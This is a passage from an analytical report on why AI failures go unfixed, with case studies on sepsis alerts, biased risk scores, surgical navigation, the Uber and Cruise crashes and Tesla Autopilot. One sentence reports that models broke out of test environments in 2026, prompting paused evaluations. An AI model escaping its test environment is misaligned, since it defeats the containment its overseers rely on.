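society's expected loss = 1% × $500 million = $5 million a year

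firm's expected loss = 10% × $5 million = $0.5 million a year

| Per year | Firm | Society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided by the fix | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the fix | $2 million | $2 million |
| Gain or loss from fixing | −$1.5 million | +$3 million |

The fix would leave society $3 million a year better off but the firm $1.5 million worse off, so a firm that looks only at its own accounts will not pay for it. Such a firm would pay only if it had to bear at least 40% of the $5 million in harm, which is the $2 million the fix costs.

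The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to think that AI companies often bear only part of the harm their systems cause. Li and colleagues found that most people harmed in reported generative-AI incidents had not used the system. A woman whose face appears in a fake video, for example, can't respond by cancelling a subscription. When a hospital buys a triage tool, any delays it causes fall on patients, who may be unable to prove that the software made a difference even if they suspect it did.

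When several companies share the harm from a failure, it can go unfixed even if a fix would save them money overall. Suppose the developer and the hospital each had to bear 25% of the harm in the example. Each would expect to lose $1.25 million a year. Spending $2 million on a fix would save them $2.5 million together, but neither would gain by paying for it alone. They could split the bill, but first both would have to know about the risk, and the hospital may know only what it read in the developer's brochure.

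This kind of split is common because many companies build their products on another company's model. Strauss and colleagues point out that the safeguards in a developer's own chatbot may not apply when a business connects directly to the underlying model. Responsibility for safety then passes to the business. Strauss and colleagues found almost no published research on how many of these businesses install their own safeguards, or how well those safeguards work.

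Businesses that deploy AI seem to be taking more responsibility. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The most common obstacles to doing more were gaps in knowledge (59%) and tight budgets (48%). However, a business can have a policy and still never test the product it has bought. The survey excluded China and relied on business leaders' accounts of their own organisations.

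### Years without an accident

A firm that leaves the $2 million fault alone will probably see nothing go wrong for a long time. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of ten years without one is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%

When the risk of failure is 1% a year, ten years without a failure are likely, and the risk in the eleventh year is still 1%. A manager might nevertheless conclude from those ten years that the engineers had exaggerated the risk.

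The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar pattern the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Those shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each decision departed only slightly from the one before, so this could happen without anyone being reckless.

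AI developers could drift in the same way. A company might skip one test to meet a deadline, hear of no injuries, and skip it again for the next model. The comparison is limited, though, because the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident, while a popular chatbot may answer millions of questions in a day. A year without reported harm from a chatbot could therefore be strong evidence that a failure is rare, but only if someone checks the answers and follows up on what happened to users. Without that monitoring, it shows only that no complaint got enough attention.

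To show that this happened in a particular case, an investigator would need evidence that people noticed the defect and then responded to it less strictly as the system kept running without incident.

### Publishing failures invites lawsuits

A company that investigates a failure creates records that can be used against it. If a patient sues over the triage tool, a March test report describing missed heart attacks could prove that the vendor knew, while a vendor that never ran the test would have no such report. Strauss and colleagues call corporate secrecy "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". Detailed logs can reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, and outside researchers need them to measure harm.

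The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Some of the largest gaps in disclosure concerned what happens after a model's release. Fear of lawsuits or of helping rivals could explain the fall, but the scores don't show which.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make products safer. Mills reports that AI optimists, including President Trump, cite civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to take care. The cost example supports them, since a firm that had to pay for 40% or more of the harm would fix the fault. But this works only if the firm knows about the fault. Liability encourages companies to test for faults if courts punish those that didn't test, but discourages testing if courts punish only those that tested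 and found a fault.

Strauss and colleagues suggest protecting companies that share their records with approved researchers. They compare this to the American law that shields banks that report suspicious transactions in good faith. Such protection would remove one reason for secrecy, though companies would still worry about their competitors.

### What staff and companies say

Most of the evidence so far concerns incentives. People who work at AI companies can say whether these incentives affect decisions, and several have done so publicly.

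Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign rivals than on safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

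Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of this account. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than humans does what humans intend.

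Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February. Anthropic also removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Because the removal changed a company commitment, it is stronger evidence than an opinion, but it does not show why Anthropic made the change. By late November, many employees at both companies doubted that their most capable internal models could be released safely, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

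Executives at both companies reply that safety and capability do not inherently conflict. Nolan writes that, in their view, more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, but adds that the consequences can be more severe when they don't. The tests of AI agents described earlier partly support the executives, because newer models broke fewer rules but had become only slightly more consistent. Both companies have also acted on some failures, and they paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026 after their models broke out of test environments.

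*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's resignation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the leading developers to coordinate it. His request fits what the staff said about competition, since a company that could slow down without losing ground would not need its rivals to join. It also fits Anthropic's stated view that a slowdown by careful companies alone would leave AI development to careless ones, so it does not show whether the company gives its own failures enough attention.

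The staff's statements are good evidence that competition influences decisions, because the staff have first-hand knowledge and Marks and Hubinger were criticising an industry that still employed them. But the statements mostly concern catastrophes that future systems might cause, and as reported, none identifies a known fault that a manager chose to leave in a product.

Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about such catastrophes can draw attention away from ordinary failures. They trace much corporate safety research to a school of thought whose followers see the model as the source of danger and focus on unlikely but disastrous events. If they are right, a company could spend generously on safety and still neglect bad medical advice from its chatbot. Their evidence is mainly a history of ideas and the topics of published papers, so the effect on budgets is uncertain. Some work also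 helps with both catastrophic and ordinary failures. A tool that monitors an AI agent for signs of rebellion might also detect when it is about to delete the wrong files.

### When it is reasonable to accept a failure

Developers have other explanations for a known or undiscovered failure, and some of them are good. Every team has more faults than it has time to fix. If the fix in the cost example cost $8 million a year and prevented only $5 million of harm, society would do better to live with the risk and compensate the victims. Even the $2 million fix could be a mistake if the same money would prevent $10 million of harm elsewhere. Repairs can also cause new problems. Stanford HAI describes studies in which training that improved one quality, such as safety, made another, such as accuracy, worse.

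This explanation and the charge of neglect predict different behavior. A team that sets priorities sensibly will count the harm to everyone, deal with the gravest failures first and tell users which ones remain, while a team that counts only its own losses will work on whatever is embarrassing or expensive for the company. In the investor filings that Chincholikar and Chawla examined, companies mostly disclosed incidents that had cost them money, and severity made no detectable difference to whether they disclosed an incident. That looks more like the second pattern, though what companies disclosed may differ from what they repaired.

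Some failures also appear only in use. Strauss and colleagues, who are critical of the companies, explain the limits of testing beforehand. A benchmark uses questions with known answers, so it covers failures that researchers know how to look for. A model's answers also depend on the wording of a request, the software around the model and the way people use it over months, so no developer could test every combination.

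The limits of testing can excuse a company for releasing a product with an undiscovered failure, but not for failing to monitor it afterwards, because a developer who expects surprises has even more reason to watch for them. Published research on such monitoring is scarce. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers about moderating or filtering a system's inputs and outputs. They estimate that only 15% to 35% of the papers on testing dealt substantially with systems in use. Companies do collect detailed records of their products' behaviour, however, and may study them privately.

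The last defence is that a useful system helps nobody while it waits for more tests. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) includes this loss in an economic model of a leading AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator tries to reduce the risk of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

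In Gan's model, a company can do more safety research without delaying new capabilities if it takes the computing power from customers, who get less service for a time. Under the baseline assumptions, this reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Also taking computing power from capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point, even under the best rule Gan tested. These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Still, the model shows that a company may be able to do more safety research by giving up some of this year's sales, even when it says the research would slow progress.

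Delaying a product that is ready now can do real harm. Suppose a sepsis alert would save a net ten lives a month, after counting one patient a month who dies because nurses trusted the alert when it missed the infection. Engineers know how to prevent these deaths, but the fix will take two months. Waiting for it would lose a net 20 lives. The repaired alert would save one more life a month than the faulty one, so it would need 20 months to make up the loss.

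The hospital could also switch the alert on now and install the fix as soon as it is ready. That saves the 20 lives and leaves patients exposed to the fault for only two months. The harm from delay can therefore justify releasing a system with a known failure, but it can't justify leaving the failure in place once the system is running. It also doesn't excuse not telling the nurses about the fault, because a warning to check patients themselves would delay nothing and might save some of the patients the alert misses.

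## What harm has followed in medicine?

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers published a thorough count of the sepsis cases it missed. Without such a count, a hospital can't judge whether a faulty alert is better than no alert. Across medicine, the evidence for missed diagnoses and missed care is much stronger than the evidence for injuries and deaths, even though harm should be easier to trace than in most fields because hospitals record what happens to each patient.

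### An alert that missed two-thirds of cases

More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released a model that uses patients' records to repeatedly score their risk of sepsis. The company had developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

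In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, in which people who did not build a model test it on patients from somewhere else. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and checked whether the alert would have gone off before staff recognised the infection. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

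| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

share of sepsis cases caught = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

patients flagged per case caught = 6,971 / 843 = 8.3

The model was right about 80% of the stays, while an alert that never went off would have been right about 93% of them. Of the 843 patients the alert correctly flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

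Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would spare doctors and nurses some false alarms, but it can't catch any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably add to them. The threshold was also within the range that Epic recommended, according to Jercich. Epic pointed out, fairly, that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

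The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's own analysis and 0.63 in the Michigan study, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had trained its model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that the current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, did not exist when it developed the first model.

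This is a reasonable defence of the definition but not of the timing, because a warning that arrives after the doctor has acted is late under any definition. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. Apparently the model relied partly on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

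A hospital could have discovered this with little work. The model had already stored its scores during routine care, so the researchers only had to retrieve them and compare them with patients' outcomes. The failure was therefore knowable by the standard set out earlier. No public evidence shows that Epic knew its alert would miss two-thirds of cases and released it anyway. The case fits better under the failures that nobody tested for or monitored, and hospitals share responsibility for that with Epic.

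### From missed cases to deaths

The Michigan study measured missed detections, not deaths caused by the alert. A missed case leads to harm only if staff would have acted sooner without the alert, perhaps because they had come to rely on it. False alarms can also draw staff away from sicker patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. That figure can't be multiplied by the 1,709 missed patients to estimate deaths, because nobody knows how many of them were treated late or whether the alert contributed to the delay.

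The one randomised trial of the alert found a benefit. In 2019 MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tried Epic's model on 598 emergency patients. Staff saw the alerts for 285 of them but not for the other 313, whose alerts were silenced, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021) reports that the first group received antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital. That measure combines survival with length of stay, so the result does not establish that the alert saved lives, and the trial covered only one emergency department. MetroHealth sent its alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, and a mediocre alert may well be useful when someone is ready to act on it.

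The model might not work as well in one hospital as it had in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use.

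Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. Each hospital can now train the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. When they set it to catch 60% of cases, staff would have had to check four to eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. At Michigan, the model had no reliable score for 30% of patients with sepsis, who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before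 a blood count came back.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, but perhaps most troubling, more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. Some of them may have tuned it carefully or built a response like MetroHealth's, but any that did neither can no longer claim that the failure was unknown. Wong and colleagues did not study mortality under either version, so the number of patients harmed is unknown.

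### Spending in place of illness

Many US health systems use a risk score to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. The developers of one widely used score trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that this choice put sicker Black patients behind healthier white ones.

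The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses, 58% more than the 1.20 for white patients. Their care cost $8,442 a year, only 12% more than the $7,540 for white patients, because they received less treatment for the same illnesses. A score based on spending therefore reflects only a small part of the difference in health. The average Black patient was in the 52nd percentile of risk and the average white patient in the 50th.

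Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

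If the developers had compared the score with later spending, they would have found nothing wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score later cost about the same. To find the problem, they would have had to compare the score with diagnoses or blood tests, which hospitals already held. The researchers accepted that spending was in some ways a reasonable choice, since sicker people generally cost more. This is a clear example of a failure that nobody tested for, and there is no sign that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients.

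The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of spending and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. This shows that the fault could be fixed, but not how many health systems adopted the fix. The study gives good evidence that patients lost places in a programme meant to help them, but it did not track how many became sicker as a result.

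### Injuries during sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in full by Tuoi Tre News, examined reports from users and companies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the four years after AI was added, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

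Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but Reuters gives no count of TruDi operations for either period, so the rise does not show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame, and it sometimes receives several about the same event. Most reports about AI devices do not concern the AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen of the 1,401 were claims that a Medtronic heart monitor had failed to recognise an abnormal rhythm or pause. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one event.

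The two patients who had strokes, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, are suing in Texas. The same surgeon operated on both, in June 2022 and May 2023. Fernihough's complaint alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that the surgeon warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent accepted a goal of "only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". If a court found all of this to be true, Acclarent would clearly have released a system with a known failure. The danger to patients would still depend heavily on whether the 80% describes how often the software labels a piece of anatomy correctly or how often it locates an instrument within some distance of its true position.

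These are still allegations. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents confidential. By 2024 the surgeon had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent, which complicates his position as a witness for either side. Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and any injury. Both suits were continuing when Reuters published in February 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), a late-March entry on Ralph's case, also records an allegation and a denial but no ruling.

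One official record shows that TruDi could mislead a surgeon. In September 2023 Acclarent told hospitals to stop using certain surgical scraping tools with the system until they had installed new software, because the screen could show the tip of the tool in the wrong place. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the possible results included leaking brain fluid and damage to the base of the skull. The agency attributed the problem to a software design change. The notice covered 141 units and did not mention AI. It concerned scraping tools, whereas Ralph and Fernihough had operations in which the surgeon inflates a balloon in the sinus. The recall makes the kind of failure alleged in the lawsuits more believable, but it doesn't connect it to the AI or to either stroke.

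### Devices recalled within a year

TruDi is one of more than a thousand AI devices that the FDA has authorised. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 devices against the agency's recall records and linked 60 of them, or 6.3%, to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. The share that came within a year of clearance was 43%, about twice the rate for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route, which does not require trials on patients.

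The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number and a device, so one fault affecting five products would count five times. A recall may be a software update rather than a withdrawal from hospitals, and it does not mean that a patient was hurt. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the researchers' figures, but it did not name an error in them.

The study's most relevant finding on neglect is that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. That link looks less secure in a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), which followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with no information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84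 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The direction is the same in both studies, and it makes sense that testing would catch faults early, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner, which would fit the competitive pressure described in the previous section. But the analysis did not adjust for sales, and large companies sell more units and employ more people to look for faults.

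### A system tested against ordinary care

AI-supported breast screening in Sweden had a much better test, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women whose full results Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

The trial also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include cancers that screening missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. This matters because finding more tumours helps women only if some of those tumours would otherwise have become dangerous. Like the sepsis studies, the trial measured detection and does not show that the AI prevented deaths.

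The Swedish system and the troubled ones all give information to professionals, who are supposed to make the decision. They all make mistakes too, and even with AI the radiologists missed about one cancer in five. So a miss rate alone cannot distinguish a responsible deployment from a negligent one.

These cases differ in what people measured before relying on the system. The Swedish researchers compared AI-supported screening with the care women would have received anyway, and followed the women after the scan to find cancers it had missed. Epic checked its first model against billing codes and the timing of doctors' decisions, and the developers of the care-management score designed it to predict spending. Both companies had data on very large numbers of patients, but more data would not have corrected the wrong target. No published comparison shows whether surgeons using TruDi injured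 fewer or more patients after AI was added to it.

A good trial result does not prove that a system is safe. MetroHealth's trial found a benefit from the same sepsis model that did badly in Michigan, and the Swedish results may not carry over to a clinic with different scanners or less experienced radiologists. A 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew found that AI programs with strong results before launch often did worse in varied real-world settings. Hospitals that run trials probably train their staff better, which would make their systems look safer regardless of the software's quality.

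A hospital can find out how a system behaves on its own wards without running a large volunteer trial. Before deciding whether to use the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, ran it for more than five months without showing the scores to staff. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores with the records of 198,494 encounters. At a balanced setting, the model would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically about three and a half hours early, and staff would have had to check about nine flagged patients for each real case. The managers could then decide whether the extra warning was worth the extra work, without having exposed any patients to the model's mistakes.

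## What harm has followed from automated driving?

An automated car records its speed, what its sensors detected and when it braked. This gives crash investigators more evidence than hospitals, which rarely work out how a missed alert contributed to a particular death. In their reports on crashes in Arizona in 2018 and California in 2023, investigators traced each pedestrian's injuries to specific design decisions.

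### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists what the software made of the woman in her last 5.6 seconds:

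| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path, or action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Travelling along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
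| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to use that time. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As she walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, none of them crossing. It also was not designed to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. To predict her path from her movement, it would have had to keep classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

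When the software finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded to alert the operator. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely without exceeding a set limit, which was below what the car's brakes could do. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have reduced the force of the impact. The car struck the woman at 39 mph.

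Volvo's emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving the car. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. By the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and resolved the braking conflict with Volvo, and it kept both systems on. Uber could probably have solved these technical problems earlier.

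### The operator as the only backup

With the other safeguards weakened or off, the woman's safety depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She last looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

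The NTSB also found that Uber should have planned for such distraction. People monitor automation badly, and research cited in the report found that they catch fewer failures when failures are rare. Because of this automation bias, drivers can become less watchful as the system improves. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her little reason to expect trouble.

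Uber originally put two employees in each test car. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, it removed the second employee, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the remaining operator. Supervisors rarely checked the video, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

Uber also knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely, but the company had not prepared its software for them. Uber had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, poor supervision and a failure to address complacency as contributing causes, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

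The case supports the charge of neglect unusually well, because Uber knew of the hazard, disabled a safeguard and seldom monitored its operators. These are official findings by the NTSB, though it does not decide legal fault. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. It accepted that a brief delay before braking can make technical sense in an experimental system that raises false alarms. But a developer that builds in such a delay needs other safeguards, and Uber had been removing them.

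### What the Cruise car did after it stopped

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco walked into a crosswalk against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructed the event from reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. It then tracked her as she stopped in front of the Nissan, but did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi began to lose track of her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The taxi could have avoided her by braking immediately, but it braked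 too late and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it, then started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after one. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped when it detected that its wheels were slipping. It might otherwise have gone as far as 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

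Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect software to track a pedestrian through such a collision. That is a reasonable defence of the first impact, which many human drivers might not have avoided either, but a much weaker defence of the dragging. The engineers Cruise hired conceded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

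The same engineers found no hardware or software fault. The car did what its designers intended after a side impact, so this was an unsafe interaction, the kind system-theoretic process analysis looks for. Pulling over is usually sensible, and the city had complained about Cruise cars blocking traffic and emergency crews. But *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the car could have waited for remote staff to confirm it was safe to move. The staff had live video within about five seconds of the impact, so a short wait might have prevented the dragging.

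No public evidence shows that Cruise knew its cars might keep driving with a person underneath. A team listing failure modes could have found the problem by asking what happens if the software misjudges a collision, so the case fits best under failures that nobody tested for. A safety driver in the car might also have prevented the dragging, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* says Cruise prioritized running without one.

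### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. That day Cruise briefed the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet trouble probably kept both agencies from seeing the end of the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

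Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later. Its written report that day did not mention the dragging, although the rules required a description of events after the crash. A paralegal prepared the ten-day report without checking with the company's lawyers and wrote that there were no updates.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone meant to mislead them. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Cruise's later admission is stronger evidence. The company agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

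The woman survived life-threatening injuries and reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, and later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, as Newsday reported. The company maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise cut 24% of its staff, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

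Withholding facts about a failure can also endanger people who were not in the crash. Until Cruise changed the software, any of its cars could have repeated the mistake, and regulators could not judge that risk without knowing what had happened.

### Tesla's Autopilot and inattentive drivers

Uber's operator was a trained employee with a camera pointed at her, whereas Tesla relied on ordinary customers for the same kind of attention. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

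NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash. In the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicle for an average of eight seconds. Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than a second before impact. Tesla used hands on the wheel as a proxy for attention, but a driver can keep them there while looking at a phone.

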